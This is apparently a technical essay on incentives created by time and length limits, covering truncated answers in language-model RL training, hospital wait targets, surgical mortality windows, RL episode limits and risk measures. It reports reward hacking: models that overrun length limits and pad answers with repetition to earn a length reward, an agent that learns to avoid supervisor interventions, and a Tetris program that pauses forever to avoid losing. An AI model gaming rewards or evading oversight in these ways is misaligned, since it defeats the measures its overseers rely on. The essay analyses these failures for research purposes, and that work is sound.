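| Treatment of cut answers | Share of answers cut | Accuracy of finished answers | Overall training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as wrong | Fell | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Masked, but counted in the average | Between the other two | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
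| Masked and left out of the average | Rose steadily | Rose | Fell |

The last treatment improved accuracy on finished answers, as He and colleagues had hoped, but the model finished fewer answers and solved fewer problems within the limit. They write that this "appears to be a form of reward hacking".

The three results fall in the order we would expect from how the group average is calculated. When cut answers count as wrong, finishing is always at least as good as running over. When they are masked but still counted in the average, they lower it, so finished answers have a positive advantage overall. This effect grows as the model runs over more often. If six of the eight answers were cut and one of the other two was right, finishing would be worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 12.5%. If the developers left the six out of the average, the threshold would remain at 50%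 and nothing would discourage the model from running over even more.

Leaving cut answers out of the average can also remove useful training signal. If five of eight answers are right and three are cut, the finished answers all have the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the cut answers are included, each right answer has an advantage of +0.77, which teaches the model to finish similar problems.

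However, the experiment doesn't prove that the model exceeded the length limit because it was stuck. Masking also removes the penalty for length, so answers could have grown longer even where the model was doing well. Checking whether the additional truncated answers came mainly from problems the model was likely to get wrong could distinguish these explanations.

He and colleagues tested the models on the 2024 AIME with room for about 32,000 tokens, and all three treatments gave the same accuracy. Masking had neither harmed nor improved the model's mathematics, despite the higher accuracy on finished answers during training. They suggest that the model may have learned less with masking because each update used fewer answers as more of them were cut off.

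They decided against masking because scoring truncated answers as wrong saved tokens. After the first stage, the model's answers on the AIME averaged about 5,400 tokens, compared with about 12,500 before training, at similar accuracy. The model still learned to write longer answers later. In another experiment, they raised the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens after 540 steps, and both length and accuracy started to rise immediately. Within about 500 more steps, the model matched one that had trained with the higher limit throughout, at about 60% on the AIME. Starting with the lower limit saved about 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps.

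### Different results at different limits

A month after the Skywork report, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that masking did help at a limit of 8,000 tokens. The Nvidia team also trained a model with 7 billion parameters, raising the limit in stages. At the start of the first stage, the limit cut off about 30% of answers. Masking helped less at 16,000 tokens and hardly at all at 24,000. At 32,000, the model did better when cut-off answers counted as wrong.

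The next table gives the accuracy of two models trained on mathematics with the 32,000-token limit. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems, and v5 and v6 cover different periods.

| Test | Room for 32,000 tokens: masked | Room for 32,000 tokens: scored as wrong | Room for 64,000 tokens: masked | Room for 64,000 tokens: scored as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2% | 71.4% | 72.4% | 73.0% |
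| AIME 2025 | 62.3% | 63.5% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1% | 48.0% | 45.7% | 48.7% |

The differences on the AIME are too small to mean much. The Nvidia team reports a standard deviation of 0.7 points for a 2024 AIME score averaged over 64 attempts, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 1.2 points between two models. The gap on the newer programming problems is larger, at about three points. The eight comparisons also aren't independent, because they all involve the same two models. But the table doesn't support an earlier claim from the team behind DeepCoder, a programming model, that masking helps a model use a higher length limit.

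Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* when they tested two versions of Qwen3-8B with limits of 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens. Masking helped substantially at 8,000 tokens and much less at 20,000. Answers were shorter with masking than without it at the 8,000-token limit, but longer at the 20,000-token limit.

They attribute the difference to the kinds of answers each limit cuts off. Many of the answers cut off at 20,000 tokens repeated themselves endlessly, so masking mostly removed useless text. At 8,000, more of them were ordinary reasoning that needed more tokens. Liu and colleagues at Alibaba say that masking at the lower limit encourages conciseness, but it isn't obvious why removing a penalty for length should do this.

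One possible reason is that some of the cut-off answers in their experiments were marked correct. Weaker models sometimes gave the correct result and then kept writing until they hit the length limit. The checking program found the result and gave the full reward, so training didn't discourage the rambling. Masking removes this reward and might therefore shorten answers. It wouldn't have had the same effect in the Skywork experiment, where cut-off answers earned no reward.

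The Alibaba team also measured what share of the cut-off answers ended in endless repetition. In the version of Qwen3-8B that had already learned to follow instructions, this share grew during training without masking but fell and stayed low with it. They conclude that masking helps the model learn when to stop, which is plausible, since the model no longer learns from text that breaks off in the middle. However, the share can also fall because other kinds of cut-off answer become more common. For example, if 10 of 20 cut-off answers are repetitive and masking adds 20 that are long but sensible, the share falls from 50% to 25% without any repetition being prevented.

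Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, studied masking in models that write code. They found that masking a larger share of the cut-off answers made answer length grow faster and end closer to the limit. With more masking, accuracy rose quickly but then fell, peaking earlier and lower than with less masking. The model's answers to the same problem also became less varied as masking increased.

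MicroCoder-GRPO masks a truncated answer only if the checker has not found it incorrect and its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them. It then masks a random portion of the answers that qualify. The token comparison is meant to identify endless repetition, but taken literally it catches only some loops. If a model repeats the same 64 tokens, the two blocks match and the answer is penalised, but if it repeats the same 100 tokens, they differ and the answer may still be masked.

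This selective masking gave more stable training and better final accuracy than masking all cut answers or none. Li and colleagues used MicroCoder-GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model with a limit of 4,000 tokens, then tested it with a limit of 8,000. It solved 38.7% of the LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 36.3% for a model trained with some of Yu and colleagues' techniques. MicroCoder-GRPO also changes how randomly the model chooses its words during training, so selective masking may not account for the whole difference.

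### What could reconcile the results

The studies may disagree largely because they cut different kinds of answers. Let c be the share of cut answers that would have been right if allowed to finish, and m the accuracy of the finished answers. Scoring cut answers as wrong treats c as zero, while masking them and leaving them out of the average treats c as equal to m. Masking is closer to the truth when c is more than half of m. For example, if 60% of finished answers are right, masking is more accurate when more than 30% of cut answers would have been right.

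An 8,000-token limit cuts off many good answers from a model that normally writes more than 10,000 tokens on a hard problem, so c may well be high enough for masking to help. At 20,000 or 32,000 tokens, more of the cut answers are loops or failed attempts that would still fail with more tokens, so scoring them as wrong is nearly correct. This fits the Nvidia and Alibaba results.

It might also explain why masking helped Nvidia but not Skywork at about 8,000 tokens. For this stage, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia chose fairly easy problems, most of which DeepSeek's R1 could answer in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. A model that runs past 8,000 tokens on an easy problem has a good chance of eventually getting it right. At Skywork, He and colleagues used a wider range of problems, leaving out only those that their starting model always or never solved. But neither team measured c, so this is a guess. A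 fairly easy check would be to let a sample of the cut answers run on to 32,000 tokens and count how many were right.

The value of c can also change during training. If a model learns to exceed the length limit when it is stuck, more of its truncated answers would have been wrong anyway, and masking will give them too much credit. Masking could then help at first and do harm later, as in the early peak and decline that Li and colleagues observed.

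How developers mask also matters. The formula for MicroCoder-GRPO keeps cut answers in the group average, like the milder of Skywork's two versions, yet lengths still grew towards the limit. This may be because Li and colleagues used Qwen3 models, which they report tend to write longer answers as training goes on, while the older Qwen2.5 models keep the same length or become briefer. Masking removes a pressure against long answers, so its effect should depend on how strongly the model tends to write more. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the model in Skywork's experiment was based on Qwen2.5 and also exceeded the limit more often when cut answers were left out of the average.

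The teams also disagree about whether a short length limit early in training does lasting harm. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia found that it helped. The 8,000-token stage lowered their model's score on the 2025 AIME from 48.4% to 44.6%, but after the next stage, at 16,000 tokens, the score rose to 56.7%. A model that skipped the first stage reached 51.8%. Li and colleagues found that short early limits made answers shorter and less varied, and that raising the limit later didn't fully undo the damage. Nvidia's model had learned from R1's very long solutions and may have benefited from learning to be concise, whereas the models Li and colleagues used may still have needed to learn to write long solutions.

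### Penalties that grow with length

Yu and colleagues later added a penalty that starts before the limit and grows gradually. If an answer is L tokens long, the reward changes by

- 0, if L is at most L_max − L_cache
- (L_max − L_cache − L)/L_cache, if L is between that point and L_max
- −1, if L is greater than L_max.

They set L_max to 20,480 tokens and L_cache to 4,096, so the penalty begins at 16,384 tokens. An answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. They add the penalty to a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a right answer of that length still scores 0.5, while a short wrong answer scores −1. A right answer that finishes within the limit always scores higher than a wrong one.

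The gradual penalty lets the model learn from answers that finished just under the length limit. With a sudden cutoff, a correct answer one token below the limit gets the same reward as a short one, but the same answer two tokens longer gets none. The gradual penalty creates an incentive to shorten answers before they reach the limit. When Yu and colleagues added it, the score on the 2024 AIME rose from 38% to 41%.

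The penalty doesn't remove their original objection to scoring cut-off answers as wrong. A sound answer that runs past the limit now gets −2 instead of −1 if its missing result counts as wrong. The penalty helps only by making such cases rarer.

Penalizing cut answers instead of masking them can also reward short wrong answers when many answers in a group run over the limit. Suppose that one of eight answers is right and gets a reward of 1, two are short and wrong and get −1 each, and five are cut and get −2 each. The average reward is −1.375, so each short wrong answer has an advantage of about +0.38, and the model learns to give such answers more often. This may be acceptable for a while if the main problem is getting the model to finish at all, but it is another reason to choose a limit that cuts few answers.

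Masking truncated answers and applying the gradual penalty at the same time would create a different problem. An answer that finished at 20,000 tokens would lose 0.88, while an answer that ran past the limit would lose nothing. The closer an answer came to the limit, the stronger the incentive to run past it would be.

A reward that grows with length can very quickly push answers to the length limit. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, tried an earlier proposal to encourage longer reasoning by adding L/L_max to the reward for a correct answer. By step 54 of training, the limit was cutting off 52.9% of answers, and accuracy had fallen badly.

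Xin and colleagues' own length reward rises until an answer uses half of the length limit and then falls. If x is the fraction of the limit used, the reward is 1 − (1 − 2x)² up to x = 0.5 and 1 − 2(2x − 1)² beyond it. An answer that uses half the limit earns 1, one that uses three quarters earns 0.5, and one that uses all of it earns −1. With this reward, few answers reached the limit. When they moved the peak to the limit, answers again grew until the limit cut many of them off. When they moved it to a tenth of the limit, answers kept shrinking, and accuracy rose early on and then fell.

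Xin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with this length reward and a reward for presenting the answer in the right format, without checking whether any answer was right. The model averaged 56.8% on three mathematics tests, compared with 53.0% for the same model trained on correct answers. But they also noticed that models sometimes repeated phrases, perhaps because repetition earned more of the length reward. A penalty near the length limit doesn't prevent this, because a model can add useless text to a short answer and still stay well below the limit.

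## Deadlines and observation windows

A time limit can be either a deadline or an observation window. A case that misses a deadline counts as late, and any further delay adds no penalty. English emergency departments, which are supposed to deal with patients within four hours, face a deadline, as do language models with a length limit on their answers. An observation window ends the record at a fixed time, so the record leaves out anything that happens later. Surgeons face one when their published results include only deaths in the first 30 days after an operation.

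The two limits push behaviour in opposite directions. A hospital gains by bringing cases inside the waiting-time limit but gains nothing by helping patients already outside it, since waits of five and fifteen hours both count as failures. Under the survival limit, it would gain by pushing a death past the limit, because a patient who dies on day 31 counts as a survivor, just like one who lives another ten years.

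### Why the latest cases wait longest

Many service targets require a certain percentage of cases to be handled within a time T. Suppose a clinic wants to see 95% of its patients within an hour. One doctor can start with a new patient every 10 minutes, and four patients have already waited 65, 55, 45 and 35 minutes.

| Wait so far | Total wait, in order of arrival | Total wait, late patient last |
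|---|---|---|
| 65 minutes | 65 | 95 |
| 55 minutes | 65 | 55 |
| 45 minutes | 65 | 55 |
| 35 minutes | 65 | 55 |
| Average | 65 | 65 |
| Seen within an hour | 0% | 75% |

The average wait is the same either way. But if the doctor sees the late patient last, three of the four patients meet the limit instead of none, and the late patient waits another half hour.

In any plan where the doctor sees a late patient while someone else is about to run out of time, swapping the two means one more patient meets the limit, and the late patient's extra wait doesn't affect the figure. The best plan for the target therefore leaves late patients until nobody else is in danger of becoming late. If new patients keep arriving as fast as the doctor can see them, that may never happen. Doctors have good reasons not to follow such a plan, especially with a very sick patient, but some other businesses are less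 reluctant.

Milner and Olsen (2008), in *Service-Level Agreements in Call Centers*, sought to explain why a call centre gave customers with contracts priority over those without only in quiet hours, when priority was worth least. They showed that this is rational if the contract sets a target for a percentile of delay, such as 80% of calls answered within 20 seconds. Their proof uses an approximation for heavy traffic, when calls take up nearly all of the centre's capacity.

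For example, a contract customer might make 1,000 calls a day, 800 of them in quiet hours. The centre can easily answer those 800 promptly, which meets the 80% target exactly. It can then leave the other 200 callers waiting during the rush while it serves customers without contracts, who might bring in more business. A customer can even get worse service with a contract than without one. In *Some phone agreements have a catch* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2005), Olsen explained that delays for the neglected calls "can be extremely long with no contractual repercussions".

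Milner and Olsen suggest that contracts should also include the second moment of delay, the average of the squared delays, which gives long waits more weight. In the clinic, the second moment is 4,225 if the doctor sees patients in order of arrival and 4,525 if the late patient goes last, so the fairer order would score better. *Staffing to Maximize Profit for Call Centers with Alternate Service-Level Agreements* (Baron and Milner, 2009) studies contracts that measure performance over a short period such as a rush hour. With a separate 80% target for the rush, the centre in the example would have to answer 160 of the 200 calls in time, though it could still neglect the other 40.

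### England's four-hour target

In 2004 England introduced a four-hour limit for emergency departments. According to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival, a target later reduced to 95%. Managers whose hospitals did badly risked losing their jobs.

A hospital could meet the limit by treating patients faster. It could also admit a patient to a ward after three hours and fifty minutes, because admission stopped the clock even if the doctors had not finished their tests. The 95% target added a cutoff for the hospital as a whole. A hospital with 10,000 patients a month could have 500 late ones without penalty. If it had only 300 by the last day, it could let up to 200 more run late, and if it had 800, it had already missed the target.

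Targets of this kind reduced waiting. Gwyn Bevan compared the health services of the UK's four countries, which had broadly similar funding and goals but put different amounts of pressure on managers. By 2002, hospital waiting times had fallen in England, where the pressure was strongest, and risen in Wales, according to LSE's summary of his research. The research also found that strong incentives led to attempts to game the system.

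*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes England's approach to managing health care as targets combined with "an element of terror". Ambulance services, for example, had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some recorded far more responses just under eight minutes than just over, and inspectors found that staff had "corrected" some of the times. Locker and Mason (2005) found a similar pattern in English emergency departments, where an unusually large number of patients left in the last 20 minutes before the four-hour limit.

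A spike like this could mean that staff worked faster, that they moved patients before they were ready, or that someone altered the records. Bevan and Hood argue more generally in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* that when a hospital reports that it has met a target, outsiders can't tell whether all is well or whether the hospital has neglected something else, met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or falsified the figures.

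### Measuring the spike and its effects

Economists estimate the size of a spike by a method called bunching. They count the cases in short intervals on both sides of the threshold and fit a smooth curve to the intervals far enough away that the threshold shouldn't affect them. The curve then gives the number of cases they would expect near the threshold if there were no target. If n_j is the number of cases observed in interval j and n̂_j is the number expected, the excess mass is

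B = Σ (n_j − n̂_j),

added up over the intervals just before the threshold. The table gives invented figures for an emergency department.

| Time in the department | Patients observed | Patients expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 3½ hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 3½ to 4 hours | 1,500 | 800 | +700 |
| 4 to 4½ hours | 100 | 600 | −500 |
| 4½ to 5 hours | 250 | 450 | −200 |
| 5 to 5½ hours | 330 | 330 | 0 |

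The excess mass is 700 patients. The same number are missing after four hours, which is a useful check because the target should change when patients leave, not how many there are. If each patient left at the midpoint of their interval, the target saved 27,000 minutes in total, or about 15 minutes for each of the 1,850 patients in the three affected intervals.

Researchers can study deaths in the same way, using patients outside the affected intervals to estimate how many of the 1,850 would have died without the target and comparing that with how many did. They need to include all 1,850, not just those who left before four hours, because staff may have chosen healthier or sicker patients to hurry through.

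*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) used bunching to study the English target and found that it shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%. Doctors also gave more treatment and admitted more patients, so the target did distort medical decisions, as critics had feared. Gruber and colleagues still conclude that the target saved lives at a reasonable cost.

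Either the shorter waits or the extra admissions could explain the lower mortality. To separate these explanations, Gruber and colleagues compared patients by severity of illness and hospitals by crowding. The results pointed to the shorter waits. A VoxEU column about the study notes that this part of the evidence is not causal. The groups may differ in other ways that affect how much patients benefit from the target.

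If shorter waits saved lives, then before the target hospitals had probably been giving too little weight to waiting times. A crude deadline could then be an improvement, even though it rewarded the wrong thing at three hours and fifty minutes. A bunching study is worse at detecting harm to patients who have waited far longer than four hours. If staff leave these patients until last, their longer waits enter the data used to fit the curve, and the method counts some of the harm as normal. The finding of lower mortality therefore doesn't show that the target was harmless for the patients who waited longest.

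### Deaths after day 30

*Key predictors of 30-day mortality in non-cardiac surgery* describes 30-day mortality, the share of patients who die within 30 days of an operation, as a key indicator of safety and quality. A fixed period makes hospitals easier to compare, and early deaths are more likely than later ones to result from the operation. But the measure misses many deaths after day 30 when patients are very ill. *Mortality in patients with normal left ventricular function requiring emergency VA-ECMO* followed 59 patients who needed a machine to support their heart and lungs after heart surgery. About half died within 30 days. Of 27 patients who survived that long, at least 7 were dead a year later, and the doctors had lost track of another 6.

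Doctors might keep a dying patient on life support for a few more days so that the death falls after day 30 and doesn't count. Some patients will always die after day 30, so later deaths alone are not evidence of gaming. Researchers can instead look at the daily hazard, the number of deaths on a given day divided by the number of patients still alive that morning. If the hazard would normally be 5 in 1,000 and doctors delayed half the deaths on days 28 to 30 by three days, it would fall to 2.5 in 1,000 on those days and rise to about 7.5 in 1,000 on days 31 to 33.

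Studies of heart surgery disagree about whether this happens. In 2014 Bryan Maxwell and colleagues analysed almost 600,000 operations in a national sample of US hospital records and reported changes in survival around day 30 that were consistent with such delays. In 2017 May Hua and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing two states with different rules. Massachusetts published deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery. New York also counted later deaths if the patient was still in hospital, so keeping a patient alive in hospital until day 31 would not have improved a surgeon's record there.

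Hua and colleagues studied about 25,000 patients in Massachusetts and 63,000 in New York. They found no change in the daily hazard at day 30 or 31 in either state, and concluded that doctors in Massachusetts did not routinely delay deaths because of the reporting limit. The study couldn't rule out occasional delays. Only about 2% of the patients died in hospital, some 500 people in Massachusetts over seven years, and few would have been close to death around day 30.

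The comparison between states makes the null result more convincing than a pattern in national records, where many things besides reporting could affect when patients die. Unlike the manager who held back invoices, doctors share decisions about life support with families, and keeping a dying patient alive to improve a statistic would violate most doctors' idea of their job. There is an incentive to delay a death, but little evidence that doctors often act on it.

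### Time limits in reinforcement learning

A learning agent has no such scruples, and its designers usually train it in episodes that end after a fixed number of steps. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, describe a popular library of simulated tasks that separates two ways for an episode to end. Termination means that the agent has reached a state that ends the task, such as a crash or a completed race. Truncation means that the task could have continued but the time ran out. (This is not the same as a truncated signal.)

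The distinction affects how the agent values its last step. Like DQN, many agents compare their estimate of a state's value with a target y. If the agent receives reward r and moves to state s′, the target is

y = r, if the episode terminates, and y = r + γv(s′) otherwise.

Here v(s′) is the agent's estimate of all later rewards, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Using an estimate in place of rewards the agent hasn't yet received is called bootstrapping. If the designer treats a time limit as a termination, the agent learns that everything after the limit is worth zero.

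Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a racing car. If the race ends after the last lap, the car can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash a moment later, because the race is over by then. But if the finish is only where the designer stopped recording, the car should slow down in time for the next corner.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) presents an even simpler case, the Last Moment problem. At each step, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap for a reward of 1. The trap has no exit and gives a reward of -1 at every later step. Suppose the episode lasts two steps.

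| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay both times | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jump immediately | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Stay, then jump | 0 | +1 | +1 |

An agent that knows how much time is left gets the most reward by jumping at the last moment, because the episode ends before the trap gives it any penalty. If the designer wants good behaviour to continue after the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, staying in the trap forever has a value of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. With bootstrapping, jumping at the last step is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8 and not jumping is worth 0, so the agent doesn't jump.

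In another of Pardo and colleagues' examples, a time limit works like a deadline and leads to risky driving. A car in a queue earns 1 point if it reaches an exit in time. At each step, it can wait in the queue, which has a 50% chance of moving it forward one place, or overtake, which has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of causing a collision that ends the episode.

If the car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better, because it gives an 80% chance of reaching the exit, compared with 50% for waiting, and a collision is no worse than arriving late. With two steps left, the car should wait first and risk overtaking only on the last step, if it is still in the queue. Its chance of reaching the exit is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%. If it overtakes immediately, the chance is 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 88%, since it can try again only in the 10% of cases in which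 it neither moves nor collides.

If the car could still earn the point after the time limit, it would have no reason to overtake. With γ at 0.99, waiting in the queue one place from the exit has a long-run value of about 0.99. Including this value at the last step makes waiting worth about 0.99 and overtaking about 0.90.

Pardo and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, to travel as far as possible. When they gave it 300 steps and included the number remaining in its input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued. This is a good result if only the distance covered in 300 steps matters, but not if the robot is supposed to keep moving.

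For the second purpose, Pardo and colleagues stopped treating time limits as terminations and let the agent bootstrap from the last state. A Hopper trained this way in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, agents had to push a cube to one target after another. They trained in 50-step episodes, usually long enough to reach one target, and were then tested for 1,000 steps. The agent with bootstrapping did far better than the one without it.

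Bootstrapping helped partly by removing a contradiction in the training data. Without it, the same position gets a high value if the agent reaches it early in an episode and almost none if it reaches it at the last step. An agent that can't observe the time remaining learns an average of the two, which is wrong in both cases. Agents also reach the time limit more often as they improve, so the contradiction gets worse during training. Pardo and colleagues suggest this is why some ordinary agents learned well at first and then stopped improving.

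Bootstrapping at time limits but not at true endings is now standard for agents that learn from stored experience, according to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026). However, the correction depends on how accurately the agent estimates the rewards that would follow the time limit. An agent that has never been in the trap has not learned that it subtracts 10 points. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from many different states, so that the agent has some experience of the states it may reach at the limit.

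Designers can also let some episodes run longer. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, calculated how many extra steps are enough. If no single reward is larger than r_max and the discount factor is γ, the rewards after k extra steps are worth at most r_max × γ^k/(1 − γ) in total, so the designer can choose k to make this as small as necessary. With rewards of at most 1 and γ at 0.99, the possible error falls below 1 point after 459 extra steps and below 0.1 after 688.

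Longer runs are expensive with real robots, and a run that ended too early may be impossible to resume. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes a way to evaluate robots from recordings that include timed-out runs. Counting all of these runs as failures underestimates the robots, because some would have succeeded with more time. The method gives a timed-out run partial credit if it reached situations similar to those in successful runs. This helps most with robots that can recover from mistakes, since they are more likely to be recovering when time runs out.

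### Episodes that end when a supervisor steps in

An ending can also act as an unintended reward or penalty. A robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal 50 steps away would score higher by crashing immediately if crashing carried no penalty. *ReBound* (2026), a study of agile driving, gives the formula for the usual treatment of collisions, which counts rewards only up to the first crash. The calculation leaves out anything that the crash makes necessary, such as reversing away from a wall.

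Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, found such a hidden penalty in a simulated moon lander. They began with a policy that had learned to land by imitation, and wanted to improve it using a supervisor program that could press an emergency stop. In one test, they gave no reward or penalty for interventions, so further training should have left the policy unchanged. But they ended the episode whenever the supervisor intervened and treated this as a termination. The lander learned to avoid interventions anyway, and its success rate collapsed.

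The lander still received some reward for behaving like the original policy, and could not collect any more of it after an episode ended. Suppose an agent expects 100 more points from an episode and the designer subtracts 1 point for an intervention. If the intervention counts as a termination, the agent loses nearly all of the 100 points as well as the 1 point the designer intended. Pronovost and colleagues therefore treat interventions as truncations. The episode still stops, but the agent bootstraps, meaning it counts the estimated value of the state it would have reached next, so it loses roughly 1 point.

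Removing the hidden penalty doesn't guarantee that an agent will do its job. In another experiment, the supervisor stopped the lander only if it descended too quickly near the ground. An earlier method, which rewards an agent only for avoiding interventions, taught the lander to hover away from the ground and never land. Hovering and landing safely both earned zero, so the agent had no reason to prefer landing. Pronovost and colleagues' method also rewards the agent for staying close to the original policy, and with it the lander learned to land.

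This indifference did more damage when the supervisor intervened late. With immediate interventions, the earlier method succeeded in 62% of landings and the new one in 99%. When interventions came 32 steps late, the earlier method's success rate fell to 1%, while the new one's stayed at 99%. A late intervention may stop a sensible action, which makes it hard for the agent to learn what it did wrong. The original policy can fill in some of the missing information, but only if it already has some skill at landing. These results all come from simulations, and human supervisors may intervene less predictably.

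If designers do want to penalise interventions, they can set the size of the penalty directly. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands, subtracts points from the steps just before a person takes over, with the largest deduction for the last step. It penalises only the first few interventions in each episode, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for completing the task. This caps the total penalty, so if the limit is three, a fourth intervention adds nothing to it, even though the person has to step in again.

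### The program that paused Tetris

An agent that can stop the clock may be able to avoid a bad ending. In 2013 the computer scientist Tom Murphy wrote a program that learned to play Nintendo games from recordings of a person playing. It looked for numbers in the console's memory that tended to rise during play, such as the score, then searched a short way ahead for button presses that would increase them further.

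The program did well in parts of Super Mario Bros. but played Tetris badly. In Tetris, the player has to fit falling pieces together to clear rows. Dropping a piece earns a few points wherever it lands, so the program piled the pieces up carelessly. When the next piece would have ended the game, the program paused the game and left it paused.

Every move except pausing led to a loss within the stretch of play the program could examine, while pausing left its numbers unchanged. A learning agent could have a similar incentive because it gives less weight to later events. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a 100-point loss after 500 paused steps counts as less than 1 point now.

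Estimating the value beyond a time limit wouldn't stop the program from pausing the game, because a game paused forever is never lost. Murphy could have prevented this by removing the pause button from the program's choices or by deducting points for every paused second.

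## Measures that look at only one part of the distribution

A call centre's target of answering 80% of calls within 20 seconds is a limit on a quantile, the waiting time that 80% of calls do not exceed. Banks limit their traders' losses with similar measures. Some developers train agents only on the agents' worst results, and others publish only a model's best results.

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

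Value-at-risk (VaR) is a quantile of losses. If a bank's 99% VaR is 10 million, the probability that it loses more than 10 million is at most 1%. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, so unlike VaR it depends on how large those losses are.

A position that gains 5 with probability 99.1% and loses 1,000 with probability 0.9% loses about 4 on average. But because the loss has a probability below 1%, the 99% VaR is −5, a gain of 5. The worst 1% of cases consist of the 0.9% that lose 1,000 and another 0.1% that gain 5, so the expected shortfall is 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 5 = 899.5.

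If the possible loss were a million, VaR would still be −5, while expected shortfall would be about 900,000. If the probability of losing 1,000 rose from 0.9% to 1.1%, VaR would jump from −5 to 1,000. A VaR limit therefore gives a trader a reason to keep the probability of a large loss just below 1%, but not to reduce the size of that loss.

VaR can also discourage traders from spreading their risks. Two independent positions of this kind each have a VaR of −5, but together they have a VaR of 995, because the chance that at least one of them fails is about 1.8%. Their joint expected shortfall is about 1,003, well below the 1,799 sum of their separate expected shortfalls. VaR violates one of the conditions that economists require of a coherent risk measure, which is that two positions together never count as riskier than the sum of their separate risks. Expected shortfall meets all of the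 conditions.

Coherence was one reason the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, endorsed expected shortfall in 2012 and 2013, as Armstrong and Brigo note in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (2017). Chen, Stadje and Zhang write in *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in non-concave optimization* (2020) that the earlier Basel II rules used VaR, as do the EU's Solvency II rules for insurers. Basel III and the Swiss Solvency Test use expected shortfall. But a few extreme observations can change expected shortfall a great deal, and some researchers argue that it is harder than VaR to check against later results. A year of 250 trading days contains only two or three days from the worst 1%.

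### How a VaR limit can deepen a crash

In 2001 Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro studied an investor with ordinary risk aversion who must satisfy a VaR limit. They found that when a large loss occurs, it is larger than it would have been without the limit. Armstrong and Brigo summarise the reason as the investor accepting larger losses in the market conditions where money is most expensive, in exchange for smaller losses in some others.

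A payout in a crash costs more than the same payout in other market conditions because so many people want insurance against a crash. Suppose the market has three possible conditions next year, and the limit allows at most a 5% probability of losing more than 10.

| Condition | Probability | Price today of receiving 1 | Result without the limit | Result with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86% | 0.73 | +10 | +10 |
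| Bad | 10% | 0.15 | −15 | −10 |
| Crash | 4% | 0.12 | −30 | −36.25 |

Without the limit, the investor has a 14% chance of losing more than 10. To comply, the investor reduces the loss in a bad year from 15 to 10, which costs 5 × 0.15 = 0.75. The investor covers this by selling insurance that pays out 6.25 in a crash, which raises 6.25 × 0.12 = 0.75. The chance of losing more than 10 falls to 4%, but the loss in a crash grows from 30 to 36.25. A real investor would probably also give up some of the gain in a normal year, so the crash loss would grow by less.

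A limit on the 95% expected shortfall would discourage this trade, which raises that figure from 27 to 31. Basak and Shapiro also studied a limit of this type and found that it led to less risky investments than the VaR limit. Chen and colleagues point out that their version weights each loss by its market price instead of its probability. In the example, selling crash insurance leaves the total market price of the losses beyond 10 unchanged at 3.15, so it would bring the investor no closer to complying.

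### Why expected shortfall can fail too

Armstrong and Brigo argue that the usual form of expected shortfall, which weights losses by probability, can also fail when a trader does not fully bear extreme losses. Their argument rests on four premises.

- Large losses hurt the trader less and less. Limited liability may put a floor under them, or each further million may simply matter less than the one before. Formally, the trader's utility from a very large loss x stays above −c|x|^η, where c is positive and η is between 0 and 1.
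- The market is complete. The trader can buy or sell any payoff that depends on the final share price, in any quantity, at a fixed price.
- In the worst outcomes, the price of receiving 1 has no upper limit relative to the probability. This is true in the Black–Scholes model, a standard model for pricing options, if the share has a higher or lower expected return than a safe bond.
- The limit applies once, to the range of possible results at the end of the period.

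If all four hold, the limit makes no difference to the utility that the trader can reach. The proof uses a bet that almost always gains a fixed amount k and very rarely loses a huge amount D. Suppose the expected shortfall in the worst share p of cases may be at most S, and the loss has a probability ε that is smaller than p. The bet satisfies the limit exactly when

D = (pS + (p − ε)k)/ε.

As ε shrinks, the permitted loss grows without bound. The table uses k = 50, p = 1% and S = 100, and prices the bet in a Black–Scholes market with zero interest and a share whose expected return is 15% a year and whose volatility is 25%. The loss occurs in the share's worst one-year outcomes.

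| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | 99% VaR | 99% expected shortfall | Price of the bet |
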